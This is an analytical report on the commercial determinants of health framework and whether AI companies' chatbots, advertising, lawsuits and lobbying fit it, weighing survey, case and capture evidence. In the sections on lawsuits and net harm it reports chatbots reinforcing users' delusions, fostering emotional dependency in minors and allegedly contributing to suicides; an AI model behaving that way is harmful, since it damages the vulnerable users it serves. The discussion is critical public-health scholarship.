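# The commercial determinants of health framework applied to AI companies' products and lobbying

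## What the commercial determinants of health framework says

The commercial determinants of health are the ways businesses affect people's health and how evenly it is spread. Public-health researchers developed the idea while studying tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels, industries whose products make people ill and whose companies have often fought laws that would limit the damage. It grew out of the social determinants of health, the conditions in which people are born, grow up, work and age. Researchers have since applied the framework to other industries, lately including social media and artificial intelligence (AI).

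### The definitions

*An overview of the commercial determinants of health* (Mialon, 2020) traces the term to a 2013 commentary by Robert West and Theresa Marteau, but Ilona Kickbusch, a German political scientist, had already used it in the title of a 2012 editorial. It became popular after Kickbusch, Allen and Franz published an article in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2016. They defined the commercial determinants as the "strategies and approaches" private businesses use to promote goods and habits that damage health. West and Marteau had defined them more broadly, as any influence on health that stems from the profit motive. Kickbusch and her co-authors objected that this definition failed to separate companies that sell harmful products from companies that sell healthy ones. McKee and Stuckler (2018) list the four channels of influence that Kickbusch identified: marketing, lobbying,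 corporate social responsibility (a company's voluntary good works) and long supply chains.

The 2016 definition did not settle what "commercial determinants of health" means. De Lacy-Vawdon and Livingstone (2020), in *Defining the commercial determinants of health*, reviewed about thirty texts and found that 19 did not define the term. They also judged most of this literature to be of low quality by traditional measures, because it was largely description and commentary with little original data.

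In 2023 *The Lancet* published a series of three papers meant to strengthen the field. The first, *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023), defines its subject as "the systems, practices and pathways through which commercial actors drive health and equity". Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues call this wording deliberately neutral. It covers good and bad effects and every kind of seller, from a market stall to a transnational corporation, along with the think tanks and business groups that act on companies' behalf.

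The 2016 definition excludes vaccine makers, because vaccines do not harm health, but the 2023 definition includes them. Gilmore and colleagues criticise drug companies for using intellectual property rights to keep prices high and so restrict access to COVID-19 vaccines. In the same passage, they mention social media's effect on mental health. The 2023 definition deliberately restores the breadth that Kickbusch and her colleagues had objected to.

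The second Lancet paper, by Jennifer Lacy-Nichols and colleagues, is about how to tell commercial entities apart. They ask researchers to study cooperatives, small firms, social enterprises, state-owned companies and investors as well as the familiar harmful industries. The third paper, *Commercial determinants of health*, by Friel, Collin and colleagues (2023), is about remedies. The *Summary Report* by VicHealth, an Australian health-promotion agency, lists the series' recommendations for each group: governments should use their power to change policy systems, companies should stop opposing health regulation and adopt new business models, and public-health workers and civil society should hold them accountable.

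### Seven practices

The model in the first paper starts from what companies do, which Gilmore and colleagues sort into seven kinds of conduct. Their examples come mostly from very large corporations.

| Practice | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Winning preferential treatment, or blocking, shaping and evading public policy | British American Tobacco paid as little as $3,000 to change a law in Burundi |
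| Scientific | Producing and using research to alter products or get results that suit the industry | Merck misrepresented a trial of its drug Vioxx and so hid evidence of harm to the heart |
| Marketing | Promoting sales | Children recognised the cartoon camel of Camel cigarettes about as well as Mickey Mouse |
| Supply chain and waste | Making, distributing and retailing products, and handling the waste | A Coca-Cola bottling plant in Kerala, India, contaminated groundwater |
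| Labour and employment | Managing employees and contract workers | Amazon's warehouse workers suffered injuries at twice the rate of workers in other companies' warehouses |
| Financial | Supporting the company's financial position | Drug firms raised the UK price of hydrocortisone, and the health service overpaid for nearly ten years |
| Reputational management | Building legitimacy and credibility | A drinks company gave heavily after the 2004 tsunami and gained direct access to Thailand's prime minister |

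Each kind of practice ranges from legal to criminal. Political practice, for instance, includes both ordinary lobbying and bribery. Gilmore and colleagues put reputational management at the centre of their diagram because the other six practices are easier for a company that people trust. Political, scientific and marketing practices cause harm mainly by raising consumption of a harmful product or delaying policies that would lower it. Labour, supply-chain and financial practices can hurt workers, neighbours and taxpayers whatever the company sells, so a firm with a useful product may still damage health.

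### Six levels, and a case from South Africa

These practices reach the individual through six levels, which the diagram shows as rings. The outermost, level 1, is the political and economic system. Level 2 is the general approach to regulation, such as a preference for letting industries regulate themselves. Level 3 is policy in particular sectors, including health, agriculture and energy. Level 4 covers the environments people live in, including schools, workplaces and the information around them. Level 5 is the final route to the body, through what people consume, what they breathe in, what care they can get and what they earn. Level 6 is the resulting illness and its unequal distribution.

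Gilmore and colleagues use the example of sugary drinks in South Africa, starting from the illness and moving outwards. At level 6, 39.6% of women and 15.4% of men are obese. Type 2 diabetes, heart disease and tooth decay are rising, and disease rates are higher among Black South Africans. At level 5, schoolchildren drink 2.3 servings of sugary drinks a day, or nearly 800 millilitres. Marketing, at level 4, helps to explain why. Drinks companies put their brands on school signs, shopfronts, billboards and television, aiming particularly at poor and mostly Black communities. They tied the brands to local music, sport and traditional clothing until the drinks became a mark of wealth. There were almost no public-health messages about sugar.

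The government could have restricted this marketing (level 3). Instead, according to the paper, companies weakened and delayed a sugar tax and front-of-pack labels by distorting the evidence that links sugary drinks to obesity, promoting voluntary measures that did not work, and gaining leverage by taking on services that the state had failed to deliver. Level 2 made this easier, because new policies had to go through long public hearings and economic impact assessments that gave more weight to business losses than to health gains. The underlying causes were at level 1. After apartheid the government had embraced neoliberalism (free markets, privatisation and light regulation), and new trade and investment agreements and deregulation of the local sugar industry made the drinks cheaper and easier to buy.

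The evidence for the lower links in this chain is fairly solid, and there are documents for the middle ones. *Industry strategies in the parliamentary process of adopting a sugar-sweetened beverage tax* maps the arguments and actions in companies' formal submissions to South African lawmakers. These submissions are good evidence of what companies argued, but they show lobbying only where the companies disclosed it. They also don't show how far the arguments changed the result, though South Africa did adopt the tax. The evidence is weakest for the outermost link, from neoliberalism to obesity. That link is plausible, but its effect has not been measured because the case includes no comparison with a country that kept tighter control of its economy.

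### The "pathological system"

The framework is a model of a system because the causes it describes form a feedback loop. Commercial actors shape political and economic rules, which then allow them to impose costs on people who never chose to incur them. Economists call these costs externalities. Governments and families pay most of the cost of treating diabetes, dealing with the social harm from alcohol and gambling, and cleaning up oil spills, which leaves them less to spend on health, welfare and the civil-society groups that monitor companies. The companies keep the profits and use them to buy further influence, making the next round of regulation harder to pass. Gilmore and colleagues call this a "pathological system".

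Tax avoidance reinforces the loop. The paper cites an estimate by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, that corporations shift 40% of the profits they make abroad into tax havens. Together with wealthy individuals' use of havens, this costs countries the equivalent of 9.2% of their health budgets on average, and lower-income countries 52.4%. Companies also shape social norms. According to the paper, the plastics industry coined the term "litter bug" and British Petroleum the term "carbon footprint", both of which shift blame from producers to individuals.

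The loop is not meant to be inevitable, since the framework includes a second version of the diagram in which governments have rebalanced the system. Tobacco fits the first version awkwardly, because many governments have taxed cigarettes heavily and banned their advertising despite the industry's wealth. A full account would have to explain both what keeps the loop going and when it breaks.

### The death estimates

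The claim that four industries account for at least a third of global deaths comes from the 2019 Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates what people die of and which risks contributed. Gilmore and colleagues use its figures to attribute 19 million of the world's 56 million deaths a year, or 34%, to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. Attributable deaths are those that, by statistical estimate, would not have occurred without exposure to the risk.

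The number measures harm from products, not from what companies did to sell them. Some people would smoke and drink even if no company had ever advertised or lobbied. The paper gives a separate and much smaller figure for company practices, just over 1.2 million deaths, and describes it as very conservative.

They also offer a higher total of 33 million deaths, or 58% of all deaths, which adds the 9 million from tobacco to other estimates of 11 million from unhealthy diets, over 10 million from fossil-fuel air pollution and 3 million from alcohol. But one death can have several causes, so this sum can count the same death more than once. If a smoker with a poor diet who lives beside a busy road dies of a heart attack, and removing any one of the three risks would have prevented the death, each of the three estimates may include it, and the sum would then count it three times. Similarly, if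 two independent risks each account for 40% of deaths from a disease, removing the first leaves 60% of the deaths, and removing the second leaves 60% of those, or 36%. Together the two risks account for 64% of deaths, not 80%. The diet figure also covers unhealthy diets as a whole, not only ultra-processed food. The 33 million is therefore better read as a rough upper bound. To the extent that the 19 million is also a sum across products, some of the same caution applies to it.

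### The industry playbook

Researchers have studied political practices most closely, largely because litigation in the 1990s forced the release of millions of internal tobacco-industry documents. Researchers used these documents to catalogue how the companies had resisted regulation. When others applied the catalogue to food, alcohol and gambling companies, they found much the same tactics. People call this shared set of tactics the industry playbook.

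Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023) give the fullest version of the playbook in *Corporate Political Activity*. They merged 11 earlier schemes, examined how 24 further papers had used them, and tested the result on seven case studies. Their version has two taxonomies, one for how companies frame an issue and one for what they do about it.

Framing rests on a simple contrast between good companies and misguided regulators, which companies apply to three things:

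- **The actors.** The company is an engine of growth and a responsible partner to government. Its opponents are incompetent, or zealots for a "nanny state".
- **The problem.** The product is harmless to most people, and the harm comes from a minority who misuse it, such as the "problem gambler".
- **The solutions.** Education and voluntary codes will work. A law that covers everybody will cost jobs, breach trade agreements or drive buyers to smugglers.

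The framework has six action strategies. Companies *seek access to policy-making*, for example by hiring former officials or by moving a decision to a friendlier jurisdiction. They *use the law*, sometimes in cases they expect to lose, because the threat of a suit can deter other governments. They *manufacture public support*. Gilmore and colleagues report that 82 third parties with links to the tobacco industry opposed the UK's proposal for standardised tobacco packaging. Companies also *shape evidence to create doubt*, for example by commissioning a parallel body of research that contradicts independent findings. They *displace public health*, for example when a food company funds exercise programmes instead of changes to diet. They *manage reputations* by polishing their own and attacking those of researchers.

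The two taxonomies are meant to work together. For example, a company may frame a policy as illegal and then act by suing. Ulucanlar and colleagues consider the core strategies regular enough across industries and countries for campaigners to predict them. Later users broadly agree that the scheme is practical. Aravena-Rivas (2025), in *The Application of Corporate Political Activity Taxonomies to Explore the Lobbying*, found it useful for classifying what food and drink companies did in Chile, though with some difficulties. The fit is not perfect everywhere. Ulucanlar and colleagues note a study of alcohol and road safety in which the industry supported measures that had little effect on sales, rather than predicting disaster as an earlier tobacco-based scheme would have suggested.

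### Criticism

The most sustained published criticism of the framework comes from Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Gilmore and colleagues name the institute among the think tanks that corporations and rich individuals founded or funded to spread neoliberal ideas, and Snowdon regards the researchers as campaigners.

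Snowdon (2025), in *Anti-Capitalism and Public Health*, argues that the field is hostile to business as such. The evidence is mostly quotation, and some of it is telling. Ulucanlar and colleagues name "neo-liberal capitalism as the fundamental cause of health harms", and Lacy-Nichols has called elsewhere for a restructuring of the world's political and economic system. However, the Lancet definition allows for benefits, and Friel and colleagues say they are proposing neither the overthrow of capitalism nor an embrace of corporate partnerships. Snowdon also concedes that the specific reforms proposed, such as closing tax loopholes and enforcing competition law, are compatible with a market economy. But a neutral definition does not guarantee a neutral inquiry. Gilmore and colleagues state that their purpose is to understand the problems, and their table of practices lists only negative effects,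 so someone who used it to assess a company would miss any benefits.

The stronger objection, made in *The Corporate Playbook* (Snowdon, 2025), is that none of the 35 papers behind the Ulucanlar taxonomies compares harmful industries with a harmless one. Without that control group, nobody can say that the tactics are unique to sellers of unhealthy goods. Health campaigners use most of them too. In the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban, the charity Action on Smoking and Health built a coalition, lobbied, had research done quickly to answer ministers, worked to split the pub trade from the tobacco companies, and raised the threat of legal action against employers. Snowdon adds that the playbook cannot be used to predict who will win, since companies use the same tactics when they lose.

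Ulucanlar and colleagues object to corporate lobbying because companies have far more money than their opponents and a financial stake in the outcome, and because they often hide what they are doing. These objections do not require the tactics to be unique to companies. A charity's coalition and an industry front group may look alike on a chart, but the front group conceals who pays for it. Ulucanlar and colleagues also claim that one can predict which tactics a company will use, which is more modest than predicting the result. Hagenaars and Mackenbach, who are sympathetic to the project, accept that limit in *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?* (2025). They write that the model helps explain why policy stalls but needs broader theories of policy change to explain breakthroughs.

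This reply works well for bribes, front groups and buried research, but less well for the rest of the list, which includes press releases, replies to public consultations and the argument that a policy is unnecessary. The taxonomy counts supporting a proposed policy as one framing claim and opposing it as several others. When companies contradict themselves, the paper calls it "hyper-adaptability" and describes it as both a strength and a weakness. It is hard to think of any political action by a company that would not fit somewhere in the taxonomy. Finding the playbook in a new industry therefore shows that its companies are trying to influence policy, and perhaps how honestly they do it. Determining whether their products harm anyone requires other evidence.

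## Whether AI products fit the framework

Public-health researchers came to AI by way of social media. Zenone, Kenworthy and Maani (2022), in *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health*, argued that social media companies belong with the industries the framework already covered. Their main case was Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They gave seven reasons:

- Platforms have addictive features such as endless scrolling, and heavy use tends to go with mental distress, particularly in young people.
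- Algorithms built to hold attention spread misinformation and hate speech.
- Companies restrict researchers' access to data, while paying for research on problems that their own platforms make worse.
- Advertisers, including alcohol companies, can target people by age, place, interests and past purchases.
- Companies form partnerships with health bodies. Meta gave the World Health Organization (WHO) $120 million in advertising credit to correct misinformation about COVID-19.
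- Charitable projects serve the business. Meta's Free Basics programme offered internet access in 28 African countries, mainly through Meta's own products.
- Companies promote self-regulation, as with the Oversight Board that Meta funds to review its decisions to remove content.

Only the points about addictive features, algorithms and targeted advertising concern the product. The other four concern the company's conduct, and a company with a harmless product could behave the same way.

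Zenone and colleagues used the 2016 definition, which covers only products and choices that damage health, so their case depends on showing harm. Their evidence of harm was mostly associations and press reports, and they called their reasons introductory. But a year later, Gilmore and colleagues wrote that Facebook's role in harming mental health, amplifying misinformation and influencing votes "has all been established", citing only the article by Zenone and colleagues.

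Leão (2025), in *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities*, adds that platforms carry other industries' marketing. Leão cites an estimate from the anti-tobacco group STOP that promotion of new tobacco products on social media reached more than 385 million people, 16 million of them minors. If some of those people take up the products and die from using them, the figures for tobacco already include their deaths. Leão also lists benefits of social media, such as reliable health information and contact with other people.

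*Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health* (Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues, July 2026) applied the term to AI itself. The BMJ published it in its *Analysis* section, which had carried an article applying the term to the arms industry ten months earlier. Sandro Galea, a co-author of the AI paper, had also co-written a 2018 framework of corporate practices that Gilmore and colleagues drew on.

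Other researchers prefer other labels. *A scoping review and expert consensus on digital determinants of health* (van Kessel, Seghers and colleagues, 2024) found 127 determinants of health that had emerged or changed as society went digital, and classed 33 of them as commercial and economic. *Beyond chatbots* (2026) proposes "Digital Social Determinant of Health" for generative AI. *Beyond social media* (Cali and van Kolfschooten, 2026) calls the chatbots that adolescents use "emerging public health technologies". *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic determinant of health". Calling AI products a "commercial" determinant needs more evidence than using the other labels, because only "commercial" attributes health effects to the companies' business decisions.

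People who call AI a commercial determinant of health may be making any of three claims:

- **AI products affect health.** To show this, researchers have to compare people who use a product with similar people who don't, ideally in a randomised trial.
- **They do so because of commercial choices**, such as designing a chatbot to keep people talking or selling advertising in it. This takes a comparison between versions of the product, or company records that show what a decision did.
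- **Their net effect is harmful, as a cigarette's is.** This takes a full count of benefits and harms.

### Effects on health

The evidence that AI affects health is strongest in medical care. Parikh and colleagues cite studies in which AI helped emergency departments decide whom to treat first. They also cite a 2019 study of an algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it was trained on past healthcare costs.

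The patients in these studies did not choose to use AI. Parikh and colleagues call this *ambient* exposure, a term borrowed from research on air pollution, where it means pollution in the shared environment. *Personal* exposure comes from someone's own behaviour, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A patient can't opt out of a hospital's triage system, so ambient exposure calls for regulation, whereas education may change how people use a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues admit that the distinction is not always clear, since someone who scrolls through a feed of health advice has chosen to scroll but not what the algorithm shows.

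Most of the evidence on chatbots and mental health comes from surveys. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people online in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Participants completed a standard questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, with 10 as the usual threshold for referral to treatment. Of the daily users, 32% scored 10 or more, against 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, income, education and other differences, daily users had 29% higher odds of reaching the threshold. The average difference was small. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

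The heaviest users were no worse off than people who used AI once a day, although the margins of error overlap. Perlis and colleagues write in their abstract that the association held particularly among younger users, but in their results it is strongest among people aged 45 to 64 and not statistically significant among those aged 18 to 24.

The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit either order equally well. Depression could plausibly lead people to use AI. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of about 1,800 US adults, found that 35.3% used chatbots at least one day a week to discuss or manage mental-health concerns. People with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of doing so. If distressed people turn to chatbots for help, surveys will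 find more depression among users even if the chatbots have no effect or help slightly.

*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a study of Chinese university students, found no association between how often students used AI and their depressive symptoms, after adjusting for other differences. Students who used AI to find information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. The association was larger for programming than for companionship. It seems unlikely that programming with a chatbot is more depressing than confiding in one, so these differences probably reflect, at least in part, which students choose which uses.

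A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Perlis and colleagues cite one in which a chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental-health symptoms seemed to help people. The trial is evidence that a chatbot can affect mental health, but the effect was a benefit, and the chatbot was not a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT.

### Commercial choices

If a chatbot makes somebody's depression worse, the reason might be that its maker designed it to keep people talking. But any fluent chatbot might have had the same effect on that person, including one that a university gave away. Researchers would have to rule out this second explanation before calling the effect commercial.

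There is some direct evidence for social media. Zenone and colleagues cite Meta's own research on Instagram and body image, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, and the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to Haugen, the company had realised that a safer algorithm would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and therefore the company's income. The evidence on chatbots so far concerns incentives more than effects.

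Advertising is the clearest example. OpenAI first tested ads in ChatGPT in the United States. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it had also launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11, 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* reports that an ad appears below an answer when a sponsored product is relevant to the conversation. OpenAI says that ads do not change the answers. It shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18, and none near conversations about health, mental health or politics. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports that it also excludes health companies as advertisers "at this time". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, has said that the company "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

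If OpenAI keeps to these rules, they prevent the most obvious harm, an ad that exploits someone's illness. But a company that sells ad space below its answers still earns more when people ask more questions, whether or not it tries to prolong their conversations. Health features can add to that revenue even if they carry no ads. According to *The Health AI Agent Rush*, OpenAI's health product deepens engagement on a platform that also earns money from advertising, while Perplexity and Anthropic restrict their health features to paying subscribers. Companies that sell subscriptions also have an incentive to prevent cancellations, and a customer who has connected years of medical records will find it hard to leave. Leão's argument about platforms would extend to chatbots if drinks or junk-food companies bought ads on them.

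None of this shows that the incentives have made anyone ill, but researchers could test whether they have. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating policy changes as natural experiments. When a company changes its safety filters, for example, researchers could compare users' health before and after. The same method would suit advertising, because OpenAI introduced it in different countries at different times. The main obstacle is that the companies control the usage data.

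Companies' choices also affect people who never use the product. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and the power stations and backup generators that supply it can pollute the air. Data workers, many of them employed by outside contractors, label training examples and screen violent or abusive material. The framework treats these as supply-chain and labour practices, and Tucker's *Navigating the global politics of artificial intelligence and healthcare* warns of damage to health along AI's "opaque, transnational value chain". Gilmore and colleagues report that precarious contracts in general harm mental and physical health, which is a reason to study data workers, though the finding is not specific to them. Deaths from the pollution are easier to estimate than deaths from chatbot use, because epidemiologists already know roughly how mortality rises with air pollution. However,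 estimates of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution already include those due to data centres, so adding them separately would count them twice. Deaths from pollution also can't show whether chatbots harm their users, since a data centre pollutes just as much when it answers a useful question.

### The lawsuits

The most serious accusations about companies' choices come from lawsuits, and courts have yet to test most of them. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that on June 1, 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and played a part in mass shootings and some users' suicides. It also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By that month more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI.

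Character.AI, which offered companion chatbots, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used them. Megan Garcia filed one in October 2024 after her teenage son's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case ended without a ruling on what caused his death. Parikh and colleagues cite Garcia's complaint and a study of teenagers to support the claim that companion chatbots foster emotional dependency, but a complaint is one side's account and is weak evidence for a general claim.

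Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Chatbots differ from social media because their replies come from the company's own system rather than from other users, which makes the company more like a manufacturer.

### Net harm: a hard case

The same general-purpose chatbot can give useful medical information to many people and reinforce delusions in a few. Parikh and colleagues report that AI helps patients understand medical terms and prepare questions for their doctors. For some people, the alternative is no help. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of them received no mental-health care.

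The evidence on delusions consists largely of individual cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) collects them and proposes a feedback loop between the chatbot and the user's beliefs. Its numbered cases include two that aren't patients: a survey of 1,004 Chinese students that mainly concerns depression and dependence, and a conceptual article about adolescents. Case reports are good evidence that something can happen, but they can't show how often, because nobody knows how many similar people used the same chatbot without trouble.

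An invented example shows why the frequency matters. Suppose that 10 million people ask the chatbot about their health. One in 100 sees a doctor sooner as a result and gains 0.01 years of healthy life, or about four days, for a total gain of 1,000 years. One in 10,000 develops a delusion they would otherwise have avoided and loses one healthy year, for a total loss of 1,000 years, so the net effect is zero. If delusions affect one person in 50,000 instead, the chatbot does good overall, and if they affect one in 2,000, it does harm. Nobody has measured any of these rates well enough to tell whether the net effect is good or harmful.

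Cigarettes don't pose this problem, because they have no medical benefit to weigh against the cancer and heart disease. For a chatbot, the comparison that matters for regulation is between the product as sold and a safer version of it, and its net effect on health may be the wrong thing to ask about. If its maker could stop it from reinforcing delusions without making its medical information worse, then the delusions are avoidable harm even if the net effect is positive. People already think about medicines this way. A drug that saves many lives may still have a side effect that its manufacturer ought to report and, where possible, reduce.

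### Why there is no death estimate

Researchers have not estimated the deaths attributable to AI use as they have for tobacco. A standard formula gives the share of deaths that a risk accounts for:

share = *p*(*RR* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]

Here *p* is the proportion of people exposed, and *RR*, the relative risk, is how many times as likely they are to die as they would be without the exposure. Multiplying the share by the number of deaths gives the attributable deaths.

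For AI, even *p* is uncertain, and a calculation needs a single value for it. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 54% of US adults had never used AI. Parikh and colleagues report another 2025 survey, of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About 26% of the people Perlis and colleagues surveyed used AI weekly or more for any reason, yet in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* 35% used it weekly for mental health. Differences in wording, timing and recruitment may explain much of this variation.

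The relative risk is a bigger problem. Parikh and colleagues write that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes. Perlis and colleagues come close, but their participants had volunteered for online panels, and the outcome was symptoms, not deaths. There may be no single relative risk, since moderate use might help people while extreme use harms them. Companies also keep updating their models, so the product may change during a year-long study. For ambient exposure, an unexposed comparison group is hard to find.

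The formula is valid only if AI use causes the depression, which the survey could not show, so applying it to the survey's data would give a worthless figure. For example, if 10.3% of people use AI daily and their 29% higher odds of depression are treated as a relative risk of 1.29, the formula attributes about 3% of moderate or severe depression to daily AI use.

Parikh and colleagues outline a better study. For 12 months, it would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression, record their chatbot use through questionnaires and phone logs, and count new cases of depression. It would still have to separate the effect of using the chatbot from the effect of giving up other activities to make time for it.

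The lack of an estimate is not evidence that AI is safe. Jafar (2024), in *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, found that US consumption of cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids began to fall one to five decades after people first suspected they were harmful. Gathering evidence took much of that time. ChatGPT has been available for only four years. But Jafar chose products that researchers eventually proved harmful, so the comparison can't show how often such suspicions are wrong.

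### Whether the framework requires net harm

AI companies fit the framework even if researchers have not shown that AI does more harm than good. The neutral Lancet definition does not require net harm, and the WHO's definition explicitly covers private-sector activities that affect health "directly or indirectly, positively or negatively" (quoted in Wilcock, Hopkin and colleagues, 2026, in *Commercial Determinants of Health*). AI companies already meet the WHO's definition, and a company whose software improved hospital triage would meet it on that ground alone.

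This reply is correct, but it makes the label much less informative, because the label then also applies to a shop that sells bicycles. A stronger claim would be that AI is an unhealthy commodity industry, meaning one whose main product causes significant damage to health. The published evidence does not support that claim for general-purpose chatbots. The claim is more plausible for companion chatbots for minors, but the case against them still rests heavily on allegations that no court has decided.

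## What AI companies do to influence policy and research

Companies ask governments for favourable laws, as charities and trade unions do. Regulatory capture is worse, because captured regulators consistently serve the industry they oversee at the public's expense. Lobbying and capture are hard to tell apart from outside, since a persuaded regulator and a captured one may write the same rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013 that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats this point for AI.

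If AI companies asked Congress to replace the states' AI laws with one national law and Congress agreed, it might have given in to pressure, or it might have decided that one law would protect people better. Showing capture would require evidence that the companies' efforts left the public with a worse law than it would otherwise have had. Most of the evidence on AI companies describes their efforts to influence policy, with very little on what those efforts achieved.

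### Capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues AI companies' efforts to influence policy and research. It draws on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies, and on ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news reports about AI regulation. It lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
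|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who move into industry jobs or own shares in companies they regulate |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting technical standards in industry groups, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring existing laws, moving to weakly regulated countries, bribery |
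| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what products can do, playing down harms |

The team then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters articles, 11 of which contained none.

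They also recorded the arguments that companies and governments used to justify their actions, and found such arguments in 49 articles. The most common was "Regulation stifles innovation", in 16% of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Eight articles both described a government that had adopted the industry's point of view and included an appeal to competitiveness.

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 articles in the first set (40%) but only two of the 75 in the Reuters set (3%). The researchers deliberately collected articles about regulation and capture for the first set, so its rates reflect their interests more than how common lobbying is. The Reuters figure is less biased in that respect, but it may be too low because most lobbying never makes the news.

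The count also depends heavily on who labels the articles. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. They then went through every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. In one case, an annotator had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence firm as economic coercion of the German government. The team removed the label and limited that mechanism to explicit threats. These discussions no doubt improved the labels, but another team using the same scheme might well reach a total far from 249.

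Birhane and colleagues also use the term "capture" inconsistently. They quote a definition in which agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated companies favour, but several of their mechanisms don't require an agency to do anything. For example, a company can break copyright law without controlling the people who enforce it. Such evasion was the second most frequent category, after the framing of public debate. Birhane and colleagues state that they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they still ask the public in their abstract to treat the "extent and breadth" of capture as an emergency. The data support the more modest conclusion that AI companies use many methods of influence and that governments sometimes repeat their arguments.

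### What companies tell regulators

US agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and invite written comments. Some scholars fear that this leads to *information capture*, in which companies gain control by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can match. If AI companies did this, business comments would probably contain more evidence than other people's.

Tran and colleagues gathered comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mainly by removing those under two pages long, most of which came from individuals. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy on comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

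Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy. But trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may reach regulators through them.

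The researchers also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, not from industry as a whole.

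That conclusion is reasonable for public comments, with some reservations. Self-citation can be appropriate, since a university that has studied a problem should tell the regulator what it found, and the study did not examine how commenters used their citations. The business category includes any firm that commented, so a few AI developers may behave differently from the average. Many of the proposals have not yet led to a regulation, so nobody can check whether comments on them had any effect. Companies also have other ways to reach officials.

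### Lobbying

The Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, reviewed the federal lobbying disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia. According to its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the three companies spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

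*Mapping the Lobbying Footprint of Harmful Industries* (Chung, Cullerton and Lacy-Nichols, 2024) gives total federal lobbying spending by four industries from 1998 to 2020. Ultra-processed food companies spent $1.15 billion (about $50 million a year), gambling companies $817 million ($36 million a year), tobacco companies $755 million ($33 million a year) and alcohol companies $541 million ($24 million a year). At their latest rate, the three AI companies would spend $30 million a year, close to the average for the whole tobacco industry. Prices have risen since 2020, which makes the AI figure look larger by comparison. But that figure excludes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which lobby on so many subjects that their spending on AI is hard to separate.

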